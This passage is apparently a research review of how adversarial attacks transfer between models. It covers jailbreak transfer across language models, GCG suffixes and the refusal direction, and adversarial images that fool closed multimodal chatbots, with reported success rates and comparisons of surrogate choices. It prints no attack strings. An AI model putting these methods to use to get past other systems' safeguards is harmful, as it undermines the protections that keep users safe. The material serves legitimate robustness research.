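The comparison works even if the models have different vocabularies or vectors of different lengths. Like CKA, it ignores rotation of a model's internal vectors. Ignoring rotation matters less for text attacks than for attacks on the vectors themselves, because each model computes its own vectors from the same words.

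### Similarity and the ranking of jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of comparing similarity directly with the share of jailbreaks that transferred. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input that jailbroke the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen input that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every successful input was stronger on the surrogate than every unsuccessful one.

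Pairs of very similar models always had a high AUROC. The AUROC of less similar pairs varied, and was also high for some of them. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC rose roughly linearly with similarity. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the correlation across all the models as loose and acknowledged that similarity might be a proxy for some other cause.

A high AUROC does not mean that most jailbreaks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 inputs worked on a target, and they were the ten strongest on the surrogate, the AUROC would be 1 even though every other input that worked on the surrogate had failed. An attacker can use AUROC to judge how well the surrogate shows which inputs to try first, but a company can't use it to estimate how many will get through.

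The tighter fit for large models is also based on little data. Only six of the 20 models have 14 billion parameters or more, which gives 15 pairs, and in four of those pairs both models come from the same family. Models in the same family tend to be more similar, as Angell pointed out, perhaps because developers trained them on the same data or trained one to imitate another. They may also have had similar safety training, which could make them vulnerable to the same jailbreaks whether or not the similarity of their representations matters.

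Angell and colleagues measured similarity four-fifths of the way through the layers because that point predicted transfer best. This is a reasonable way to explore the data, but it makes the fit look better than it would on new models.

A listener at the talk objected that refusal training might completely change what a model refuses while leaving its representations of harmless prompts almost unchanged. The models before and after training would then score as very similar, even though they would not need the same jailbreaks. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so finding a correlation anyway is stronger evidence. That is a fair answer for the models in the study, but all 20 had received safety training, so the study did not include the kind of pair the listener described.

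The published version of the paper, retitled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, makes a bolder claim. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher jailbreaks. They suggest that jailbreaks in ordinary language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

Differences in ability could also explain this result. A model must decode a request written in cipher before it can answer, and Angell noted in the talk that heavily disguised requests often fail because the model doesn't understand them. A model with 70 billion parameters may decode a message that one with 0.5 billion cannot. Personas require much less ability, so they would transfer more often even if representations played no role.

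### Making a surrogate more similar to its target

Correlations across existing models cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effects of family, size and safety training. Angell and colleagues therefore changed similarity deliberately by training each of three surrogates to imitate the replies that a target from another family gave to harmless requests.

Similarity rose in all three cases. For the largest pair, with Qwen-2.5 14B as the surrogate and Gemma-2 27B as the target, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the share of neighbours the two models had in common rose from about 44% to about 59%. Transfer also rose in all three cases, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new GCG suffixes optimized on the retrained surrogates.

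The result for the fixed jailbreaks reflects a change in which of them counted as strong on the surrogate, because the researchers averaged the target's scores over only those. The inputs and the target had not changed, so no jailbreak could have become more effective. In one example from Angell's talk, a role-play jailbreak worked very well on the original Qwen-2.5 7B but poorly on Llama-3.1 8B. After Qwen had learned to imitate Llama, it began to refuse the same jailbreak. Dropping inputs like this from the strong set raises the set's average success on the target.

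The retrained surrogate was better at predicting which existing jailbreaks would work on the target, which is useful to defenders as well as attackers. The GCG experiment supports the claim that imitation can also yield better attacks, because the researchers optimized new suffixes on each version of the surrogate.

Similarity may still not be the cause, because imitation also changes the surrogate's style of reply, its refusals and probably its gradients. If similarity were responsible, transfer should rise and level off with it. But similarity jumped early in training and then stayed nearly flat, while transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer.

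The gains were larger for the larger models, but three pairs are too few to show whether size was the reason. The method is also not strictly a transfer attack, because the attacker has to send queries to the target, although harmless ones.

### What a suffix does inside the target

Similarity between two models cannot explain why one suffix transfers between them while another fails. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied individual suffixes in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. For Qwen-2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, with different random seeds, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model.

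Most of the researchers' analysis concerns transfer between requests on one model. They tried each suffix on the 99 requests they had not optimized it for, making 990,000 attempts per model. For transfer between models, they used smaller samples of suffixes from Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

Their measurements start from the refusal direction. To find it, a researcher takes a model's average internal vector for a set of harmful requests and subtracts its average for a set of harmless ones. Earlier work had found that adding this direction to a model's internal vectors makes the model refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

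Ball and colleagues define three quantities from it:

- Refusal connectivity is how far the vector for a request, with no suffix, points along the refusal direction.
- Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that amount.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the vector at right angles to the refusal direction.

For example, suppose a model's internal vector has two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). A request has the vector (4, 1), and adding a suffix changes it to (1, 5). The refusal connectivity is 4, the suffix push is 4 − 1 = 3, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4.

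The table shows how well the three quantities together predicted whether a suffix would work. Each coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of success when a quantity rises by one standard deviation. The last column gives the marginal R², the share of variation explained by the measured quantities and their interactions, excluding unexplained differences between individual requests and suffixes. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

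| Suffixes built on → tried on | Suffix push | Refusal connectivity | Orthogonal shift | Marginal R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Vicuna → Vicuna | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2 → Llama 2 | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 → Llama 3.2 | 1.06 | −0.18* | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen | 1.34 | −1.26 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Qwen → Llama 3.2 | −0.99* | −1.64* | 1.59* | 0.04 |

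Suffix push had a clear effect on all four models. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen and by about 3 on Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift had smaller effects, and their direction varied by model.

Refusal connectivity had a significant effect only on Vicuna when tested alone, but it also had one on Qwen and Llama 2 once the regression included suffix push. A likely reason is that a suffix can push a request further from refusal when the request is strongly connected to it, so the two effects partly cancel unless the regression separates them.

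The subject of a request mattered much less. Ball and colleagues measured how similar each new request was to the one used to optimize the suffix. The suffix was slightly more likely to work on more similar requests, but similarity explained almost none of the variation (marginal R² of at most 0.048). Meade and colleagues had also found that, on fine-tuned models, suffixes optimized on one set of requests worked on requests about quite different subjects, such as hate speech.

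Much more depended on the request and the suffix. Some requests could be jailbroken with many different suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests, occasionally while failing on the one GCG had optimized them for. Katzir and Elovici saw a similar pattern with digit images, where the original image strongly affected how many targets an altered version fooled.

Dissimilar jailbreaks may also work in similar ways inside a model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that a vector derived from one class of jailbreaks could weaken others that looked quite different.

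### Testing the explanation by intervention

Suffix push is less useful as a predictor than its coefficients suggest. In the single-model tests, the researchers measured it by running the suffix on the model they were trying to jailbreak, at which point they could have read the reply to see whether the attack had worked. The regressions help explain jailbreaks by showing that successful suffixes tend to work by moving the model away from refusal. To forecast transfer to a closed model, however, an attacker would need the push on an open surrogate to predict success on a different target.

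Ball and colleagues tested whether the explanation could improve attacks. They changed GCG's objective to reward suffixes that produced a larger push on Llama 3.2. The share of successful attempts across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below the original rate at the strongest settings. Rewarding a larger orthogonal shift raised success from 1.5% to 2.7%, although these rates are based on just 29 and 53 successes.

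They also reworded requests to change their refusal connectivity. Versions with a stronger link to refusal were harder to jailbreak, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which corresponds to at most about 3% of the variation. The effects of the interventions were in the same direction as in the regressions, but they gave much weaker control over success than the large regression coefficients might suggest.

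### Why transfer works better in one direction

Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen much more often than the reverse. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that the regression showed no significant effects in that direction.

No symmetric measure can explain this difference. The cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model serves as the surrogate, and so is the neighbour overlap used by Angell and colleagues. They also averaged the AUROC over both directions, which would hide such an asymmetry.

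In the classical derivation, an asymmetry can come from the size of the target's gradients or from how far its inputs are from the decision boundary. When each of the four models was attacked with suffixes built on itself, Qwen was the easiest to jailbreak, so it may be easier to jailbreak with suffixes from any model. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two, which fits Meade and colleagues' finding that safety training affects resistance.

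The surrogate may also contribute, because a suffix that works on a resistant model may have to be stronger than one that works on an easy model. But Meade and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using resistant surrogates, perhaps because GCG so often failed to find suffixes that jailbroke them. These explanations are hard to separate with only one pair of models tested in both directions.

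### Whether similarity can replace gradient alignment

Representation similarity is the closest measure in these studies to gradient alignment, but it can be perfect when the gradients are not aligned at all. Suppose two models represent each prompt as the same two numbers, x and y. Every prompt then has the same neighbours in both models, so their similarity is 1. If the first model refuses when x is high and the second when y is high, the gradients of their refusal scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cosine between these gradients is 0, and an attack that only reduces x does not change the second model's refusal score. This is a simple version of the objection raised at Angell's talk.

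An attack could also transfer perfectly between two models with low similarity. Suppose that both models refuse when x is high, but the first represents each input as x and y, and the second as x and 100y. Their refusal scores have identical gradients. However, differences in y almost entirely determine which inputs are neighbours in the second model, so the two models may have low similarity because they share few neighbours.

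Real models could still show a strong link between the two measures, because training on similar text may lead them to use similar features for similar purposes. Angell and colleagues' results are compatible with such a link, but confirming it would require measuring both quantities on the same pairs of models. None of the three groups (Angell and colleagues, Meade and colleagues, and Ball and colleagues) did this.

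The cosine between two models' GCG gradients is usually undefined because their vocabularies differ, but Llama 2 7B and 13B share a vocabulary, and Meade and colleagues optimized some suffixes on both at once. Computing both models' gradients for the same requests and suffixes would show whether poor alignment between the gradients explains why suffixes optimized on one model failed on the other. If the gradients were well aligned, it would be more likely that the attacks were weak or that the target model was far from complying.

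The other quantities in the language-model studies also match the classical ones only in part:

| Language-model measure | Closest classical quantity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak strength on the surrogate | Confidence of the surrogate's wrong answer | Strength comes from judging sampled replies |
| Refusal connectivity | Distance from the decision boundary | It uses one internal direction and does not locate the boundary |
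| Suffix push | Rise in the target's loss | It measures the effect of an attack after the fact |

Jailbreak strength is the most useful of the three for an attacker, because measuring it requires access only to the surrogate. Its link to transfer also matches the classical finding that inputs transfer better when they fool the surrogate with high confidence.

The rule that smoother surrogates produce more transferable attacks remains largely untested for text. Lin et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, attribute poor transfer to adversarial sequences that overfit the surrogate's parameters, the same reasoning that led Demontis and colleagues to prefer smooth surrogates. Angell and colleagues retrained their surrogates, but to make them resemble the target rather than smoother.

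Predictions about a new target have worked best when the models were closely related. *One Leak Away* (2025) used a pretrained model's internal representations to predict whether jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version of it that the predictor had not been trained on. For fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, accuracy was about 75% or more.

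## Adversarial images tried on closed multimodal models

An adversarial image can make a chatbot describe something that is not in the picture. This is an error of perception rather than a jailbreak, because the chatbot has not broken any rule that its developers taught it. Refusal training and output filters are unlikely to interfere with a harmless request, so these attacks show transfer to closed models more clearly than jailbreaks do.

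*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which several later attacks build on. Like Nie and colleagues' attack, it changes each colour value in a photograph by at most 16 steps out of 255 to make the chatbot describe a second picture, the goal image. In each of 300 rounds, M-Attack crops a random part of the photograph and adjusts the pixels so that three CLIP encoders represent that part more like the goal image.

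Li and colleagues also scored the attack by comparing the chatbot's descriptions of the two images, but set the success threshold at 0.3 instead of 0.5. On 100 photographs, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. An older attack, AttackVLM, which matches whole images using a single encoder, never exceeded 2%.

Cropping the photograph was essential. When Li and colleagues matched whole images instead, the altered photographs scored closer to the goal images on the surrogates, but the attack succeeded least often on the chatbots. They attribute this to overfitting, which is also the reasoning behind the surrogate rule. An attack that has to work on many different crops is less able to exploit a quirk in how one encoder processes one exact image.

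### Success rates on models from 2026

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) developed a stronger attack called IAU-FOA in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. The attack matches the two images part by part as well as overall, and varies the photograph's brightness and colour balance during optimization. The surrogates are three CLIP encoders; DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images; and InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model.

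In August 2026, the researchers tried IAU-FOA and two earlier attacks on five commercial models, using the same 1,000 image pairs for each. An attempt succeeded if the two descriptions had a similarity of at least 0.5.

| Target | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
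| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

A target's apparent resistance depends heavily on the attack. The success rates on the GPT-5.6 models are 35 to 42 percentage points below the rate on Claude Opus 5 under M-Attack-v2, but 14 to 20 points below it under IAU-FOA. The order of Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash also reverses between the first and last columns.

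Trying the attack on these five models was also close to a forecasting test, because none of them was used to tune it. Jia and colleagues had chosen some of the attack's settings by trying them on six earlier commercial models, so developing the method did involve queries to closed models. IAU-FOA succeeded 75.0% of the time on average on those six, compared with 66.7% on the five newer ones. The attack remained effective on the newer models, but the earlier average overestimated its success rate.

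The ranking of attacks is easier to predict. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks, including its own PRAF-Attack, on six open and six closed models. The attacks ranked in the same order on all twelve, so testing them on any one of the open models would have identified the best attack for every closed model.

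The success rates were less predictable than the rankings. PRAF-Attack succeeded 86% to 90% of the time on the open models, but 61% to 93% of the time on the closed ones. In tests on commercial image classifiers, too, rankings had carried over better than rates.

### Adding more surrogates

The surrogate rule concerns how smooth a surrogate is, but people who attack chatbots usually download their surrogates and use them unchanged, so they can more easily change the number of surrogates than their smoothness. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one that attacked Clarifai in 2016) measured how much using more surrogates helps.

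They collected 64 image classifiers of many designs, all trained on ImageNet, and built targeted attacks on randomly chosen groups of 1 to 64. They tried the images on seven other classifiers, with a budget of 8 steps out of 255. The results roughly followed the formula

success rate = α log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, C is the success rate with one surrogate and α is how quickly the rate rises. If the logarithm has base 2, α is the gain from each doubling. For example, if C is 20% and α is 10 percentage points, 2 surrogates give 30% and 64 give 80%. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps no more than going from one to two. The formula must also break down eventually, because in this example it reaches 100% at 256 surrogates.

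The result fits the reasoning behind the surrogate rule. If each surrogate's loss varies independently with variance V, the average loss of T surrogates has variance V / T, so an ensemble behaves like one surrogate with a lower loss variance. The reduction is smaller in practice because the losses of classifiers trained on the same photographs are correlated.

Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it does not explain the formula. It compares the attack's average loss across all possible models with the lowest that any image within the budget could achieve. As T becomes very large, the expected gap approaches D / (2T), where D is the number of values in the image. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so with 64 surrogates the gap would be 1,176, whereas the measured losses ranged from about 0 to 10. The theorem therefore describes ensembles far larger than any in the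 experiment. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that its assumption that the surrogates are an independent random sample of all models is not strictly true.

Adding surrogates can also cause a problem, because gradients from different classifiers often point in unrelated directions and partly cancel when averaged. Liu and colleagues found the steady logarithmic rise only with methods that reduce this conflict. A simpler method also improved with more surrogates but performed worse.

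In a separate experiment on chatbots, the researchers used up to 12 CLIP encoders as surrogates, and success again rose with the number of encoders. Using all 12 and a budget of 16, they got GPT-4o to mention a cat 99% of the time, a bird 97%, a ship 91%, a deer 89% and a car 52%. Their headline claim of over 90% success on GPT-4o is true for three of these five objects. With a budget of 8, the rates ranged from 22% to 58%.

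In these figures, an attack succeeds if the description mentions the chosen object. Under a stricter measure, which also excludes images that look badly distorted, Liu and colleagues report success rates above 30% for most objects with a budget of 8.

### Which encoders make good surrogates

Attacks transfer much better when they are built on several different encoders instead of one. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) built attacks on three CLIP encoders and then on just one of them. With one encoder, M-Attack's success rate fell from 23% to 2% on GPT-5.4 and from 49% to 1% on Claude Opus 4.6. The success rate of the researchers' own method, FRA-Attack, fell from 45% to 6% on GPT-5.4 and from 77% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6.

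Li and colleagues removed one encoder at a time from M-Attack. Each encoder divides an image into patches, and the number after the slash in its name is the patch width in pixels.

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without ViT-B/32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without ViT-B/16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without ViT-g/14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

The rate for Claude 3.5 is 26% here rather than 29% because the earlier figure used a step size that worked better against Claude. Removing ViT-B/32 almost eliminated success on Claude but had little effect on GPT-4o, where success depended most on ViT-g/14. Li and colleagues suggest that large patches capture overall structure, which matters more for attacks on Claude, and that small patches capture detail. In another test, including BLIP-2, which has a different architecture, raised success on GPT-4o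 and Gemini but lowered it on Claude.

The best surrogate depends on the target, so a general ranking of surrogate families would not have predicted these results. The encoders differ in size, patch size and training data, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters.

Results on open models offer some evidence that attacks transfer better within a family. Wang and colleagues added two surrogates, InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, to M-Attack's three CLIP encoders. The attack's success rate on InternVL3-78B, a much larger model from the same family as InternVL3-1B, rose by 23 percentage points, from 43% to 66%. On the five other open models, it rose by 8 to 11 points. However, the smallest of these gains was on InternVL3.5-14B, which is from the family's next generation.

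These studies do not test the classical surrogate rule directly, because none of them varied the regularization of a single encoder. The closest evidence comes from FRA-Attack, which instead smooths the attack by filtering out rapid pixel-to-pixel variation in the surrogates' gradients. Yuan and colleagues regard this variation as mostly specific to each surrogate. The filter raised success from 39% to 45% on GPT-5.4 and from 73% to 77% on Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it from 53% to 51% on Gemini 3 Flash.

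### Gradient alignment between surrogates

An attacker cannot measure how well a surrogate's gradients align with a closed model's, so PRAF-Attack uses alignment among the surrogates to choose which of their encoders' inner layers to match, in addition to the final layers. It computes the input gradient for each inner layer and ranks the layers by how well their gradients align with the gradient from all the final layers together.

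Without this step, average success on five targets fell from 81% to 63%, and success on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36%. This is some evidence for the alignment rule, but the drop may only show that using any inner layers helps. The best results also came from the layers ranked first, third and fifth, not from the top three. Wang and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring layers containing much the same information.

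Jia and colleagues prove that their part-by-part matching can help an attack transfer, but their proof relies on a form of the alignment rule. They assume that the target's gradient agrees better with the surrogate's gradients for matching parts of the two images than with those for mismatched parts. They say they have not shown that this holds for any closed model.

### Why the order of the providers changed

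According to the target rule, models resist attacks because their gradients are small. Outsiders cannot measure a closed model's gradients, but they can check whether some providers' models are consistently more resistant than others. M-Attack is useful for this because four groups have tried it on different generations of models.

| Test of M-Attack | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
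| Li and colleagues, threshold 0.3 | GPT-4o: 95% | Claude 3.5: 29% | Gemini 2.0: 78% |
| Li and colleagues, threshold 0.5 | GPT-4o: 61.4% | Claude 3.5: 5.5% | Gemini 2.0: 44.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, threshold 0.5 | GPT-4o: 68.1%; GPT-5.4: 23.0% | Claude 4.6: 44.2%; Claude 4.7: 52.7% | Gemini 2.5: 44.2%; Gemini 3.1: 27.9% |
| Yuan and colleagues, threshold 0.5 | GPT-5.2: 24.0%; GPT-5.4: 23.4% | Sonnet 4.6: 42.1%; Opus 4.6: 49.2% | 2.5 Flash: 42.9%; 3 Flash: 26.8% |
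| Jia and colleagues, threshold 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 21.9%; GPT-5.5: 28.5% | Sonnet 4.6: 42.5%; Opus 4.8: 53.5% | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 31.2%; 3.5 Flash: 30.9% |

Claude was by far the most resistant in 2025, but in all three 2026 studies the Claude models were easier to fool than OpenAI's newer models.

Changes in scoring and surrogates do not explain the reversal. Wang and colleagues used M-Attack's original three encoders and a threshold of 0.5. Their 68.1% success rate on GPT-4o is close to the 61.4% that Li and colleagues found at the same threshold, so the two studies are roughly comparable. The differences between model generations are much larger than that gap. Success fell by 45 percentage points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and rose by 39 from Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.6. Yuan and colleagues, who also used three CLIP encoders, found the same order.

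Jia and colleagues' results agree but are less useful for judging the effect of the surrogates. The group reports giving M-Attack all five of their surrogates, yet it succeeded on InternVL3-78B only 44% of the time. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 66% with five surrogates and 43% with three. The two groups' set-ups must have differed in some other way, so comparing their results cannot show whether the extra surrogates help against closed models.

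The most likely cause of the reversal is therefore a change in the models or the services around them. The companies may have replaced their vision encoders, trained them differently or changed how they process images before passing them to the model. Image processing alone can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues found that JPEG compression reduced M-Attack's average success rate on four open models from 61% to 41%. DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to clean up the picture, reduced it to 14%.

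Extra reasoning does not seem to be responsible. When Yuan and colleagues tested versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash that reason before answering, M-Attack's success rate changed by less than 4 percentage points. If the encoder has already misrepresented the image, the model reasons from a wrong description.

Some of Claude 3.5's original resistance may also have come from a poor match with M-Attack's surrogates. Using 12 CLIP encoders, Liu and colleagues got Claude 3.5 to mention the chosen object between 42% and 91% of the time. This was 8 to 17 points less often than GPT-4o, compared with a 66-point gap under M-Attack. The two studies scored success differently, but the smaller gap fits how much the attack on Claude depended on a single encoder.

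The provider's name is therefore a poor predictor of resistance, even for that provider's next model. Without gradient measurements, the reversal is not evidence for or against the target rule.

### Targets trained to resist

Open classifiers allow a closer test because adversarial training tends to make a network's input gradients smaller. Liu and colleagues tried their ensembles on two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, and adding ordinary surrogates raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. Adding them raised the rate by more than 70 points on a classifier protected by a filter that removes adversarial noise.

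The target rule would predict the smaller gain, but Liu and colleagues did not measure gradients. The surrogates were also ordinary classifiers, so some of the resistance may have come from a poor match between surrogates and targets, as it did with the adversarially trained VGG-16 targets. More importantly, these targets only classify images. A better test for chatbots would compare two vision-language models of the same design whose encoders had different amounts of adversarial training.

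One open vision-language model, Gemma-3-27B, appears resistant, but the evidence is weak. FRA-Attack succeeded on it 28% of the time, compared with 57% to 87% on the five other open models that Yuan and colleagues tested. But four older attacks succeeded 9% to 16% of the time on Gemma and only 0% to 2% on the others. This could happen if Gemma described images so vaguely that different pictures got similar descriptions, in which case the attacks' success rates would be weak evidence about its encoder.

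### How scoring changes the rates

The success rate depends heavily on the threshold. PRAF-Attack's rate on GPT-5.4 was 61% at a threshold of 0.5, 41% at 0.6, 18% at 0.8 and 3% at 0.9. Even on GPT-4o, it fell from 93% at 0.5 to 21% at 0.9. In the judge's instructions, scores between 0.3 and 0.5 mean related but not highly similar, so M-Attack's 95% includes some descriptions that shared only a general theme with the goal image.

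At every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 in Wang and colleagues' test of M-Attack, GPT-5.4 was the hardest of the OpenAI and Anthropic models to fool, followed by Claude 4.6, Claude 4.7 and GPT-4o. The reversal between providers is therefore more reliable than any single success rate.

Success rates also depend on how the chatbots' descriptions are judged. Li and colleagues also labelled each goal image with several keywords by hand and asked GPT-4o to look for them in the descriptions. On the test in which M-Attack had a 95% success rate against GPT-4o, 82% of the descriptions matched at least one keyword, 54% matched about half or more, and 13% matched all. Jia and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both used GPT-4o to rate similarity, so any bias in that judge would affect both sets of results.

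The choice of images can change success rates by about ten percentage points. IAU-FOA succeeded 85.5% of the time on average on the 100 pairs that Jia and colleagues used to choose settings, compared with 75.0% on the full 1,000. M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also did ten points better on the smaller set, so its pairs were probably easier, rather than unusually well suited to IAU-FOA's settings.

It is unclear why the attack works on some pairs of images and not others. The two images in successful pairs were slightly more alike than those in failed pairs, with average CLIP similarities of 0.475 and 0.466 on the closed models. That difference is too small to be much use for predicting whether a particular image will work. Wang and colleagues found that their attack worked less well when the goal image contained dense text and the photograph had strong textures.

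Attacks with the same name can give very different results in different studies. AdvDiffVLM succeeded on GPT-4o 2% of the time in Li and colleagues' test and 29% of the time in Wang and colleagues', even though the second test used a stricter threshold. For AnyAttack, the rates were 42% and 0.9%. M-Attack has been much more consistent, with rates on GPT-5.4 between 21.9% and 23.4% in three studies.

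### Why these images transfer when image jailbreaks did not

Schaeffer and colleagues let the pixels of their jailbreak images take any value, but almost none of the images worked on another model. The attacks on perception often work on closed models even though they change each pixel only slightly, so a larger perturbation budget cannot explain their success.

One likely reason is that an attack on perception only has to make the encoder represent the photograph like the goal image. The projector and the language model then process that representation as usual to produce a description. A jailbreak image has to work through the same components, where Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks seemed to fail, and also make the language model give a reply that it was trained to avoid.

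The goal of the attack is also less sensitive to how a model arranges its internal vectors. Suppose the surrogate represents an image x as f(x), and the target represents it as Qf(x), where Q is a rotation. For an altered photograph a and a goal image b,

cosine(Qf(a), Qf(b)) = cosine(f(a), f(b))

because rotating two vectors together does not change the angle between them. If the photograph resembles the goal image according to the surrogate, it resembles it equally well according to the target. By contrast, a rotation was enough to defeat the internal attacks in Gupta and colleagues' theorem.

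Although real encoders are not exact rotations of one another, the calculation shows that the attack requires the two encoders to agree on which images are alike, including adversarially altered ones. Representation similarity measures this agreement, so it may predict errors of perception better than it predicts jailbreaks. But researchers usually measure it on ordinary images, and two encoders could agree on those but not on altered ones.

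A simpler possibility is that the altered photograph contains a faint picture of the chosen object. Li and colleagues observed that the changes in failed attacks looked like uniform noise, whereas M-Attack's changes contained recognizable shapes. Liu and colleagues found that the changes looked more like the chosen object as they added surrogates. If a chatbot is partly detecting a faint cat, it need not share a hidden weakness with the surrogate to make the error. This explanation would also fit Cui and colleagues' finding that jailbreak images transferred better when their patterns resembled letters and shapes.

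Researchers could test how much of the apparent transfer is ordinary image recognition by blending the goal image faintly into the photograph, within the same budget and without a surrogate. If the chatbot often described the goal image, recognition would account for much of the transfer. Noise of the same size is not enough for an attack to succeed, because several older attacks with a budget of 16 had success rates near zero.

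Better methods also explain part of the contrast. Anyone who had tried only AttackVLM would have concluded that attacks on perception do not transfer to GPT-4o either. Image jailbreaks may also improve with better methods, and Cui and colleagues' success on GLM-4.1V suggests they have begun to.

But the two kinds of attack also respond differently to ensembles, and that difference is harder to attribute to immature methods. Going from one CLIP encoder to three raised M-Attack's success on Claude Opus 4.6 from 1% to 49%, while attacking eight vision-language models together did not help Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks transfer to a ninth, unless the models were near copies of one another. M-Attack also used only encoders as surrogates, while the jailbreaks used complete vision-language models. A fair comparison would use the same surrogates, targets and budget to test both goals, making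 the target describe another scene and making it comply with a harmful request.

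## Optimized text tried on closed language models

In the headline figures that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, adversarial suffixes succeeded 87.9% of the time on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. None of these figures is the success rate of a single suffix. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

### How the 2023 study counted successes

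Zou and colleagues optimized each suffix to work on 25 harmful requests at once. Two suffixes came from separate runs on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third came from a run that also included two Guanaco models. They joined these three to make a fourth. They tried the suffixes on 388 new requests and counted a reply as a success if it was a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, which can require human judgement to decide.

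| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with no suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All four suffixes, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The headline figures correspond to the last row, which counts a request as a success if at least one of the four suffixes worked. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are higher in the paper's text than in its table, without explanation. Individually, the short suffixes succeeded much less often, at most 47.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4.

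PaLM-2 also had more chances to fail than the other models. The researchers turned off randomness in the GPT and Claude models' replies, but left it on for PaLM-2 and collected eight replies to each input. A success rate of 31.7% over eight independent tries requires only about 4.7% per try, so the PaLM-2 column is not comparable with the others.

The longer suffix raised success on GPT-3.5 to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 to 24.2%. GPT-4 more often failed to parse the input and responded with a request for clarification. A suffix can therefore fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to safety training.

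### Did Vicuna work because it had learned from ChatGPT?

Zou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna was a good surrogate for OpenAI's models because its developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies. This makes Vicuna in some sense a partial copy of ChatGPT, and earlier work on images found that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy than between independent models.

If this is right, suffixes built on Vicuna should work best on the ChatGPT models whose replies it was trained on, and less well on models from other companies. A surrogate trained on replies from Claude or Gemini should be better for attacking that model. Vicuna should also become less useful against OpenAI's later models if they respond differently from the old ones.

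The results for suffixes built on Vicuna alone fit the first prediction when we compare OpenAI with Anthropic. The suffixes succeeded about 34% of the time on both GPT models, but only 2.6% of the time on Claude Instant 1 and never on Claude 2. The 31.7% success rate on PaLM-2 seems to count against the explanation, but it is hard to interpret because of the eight tries.

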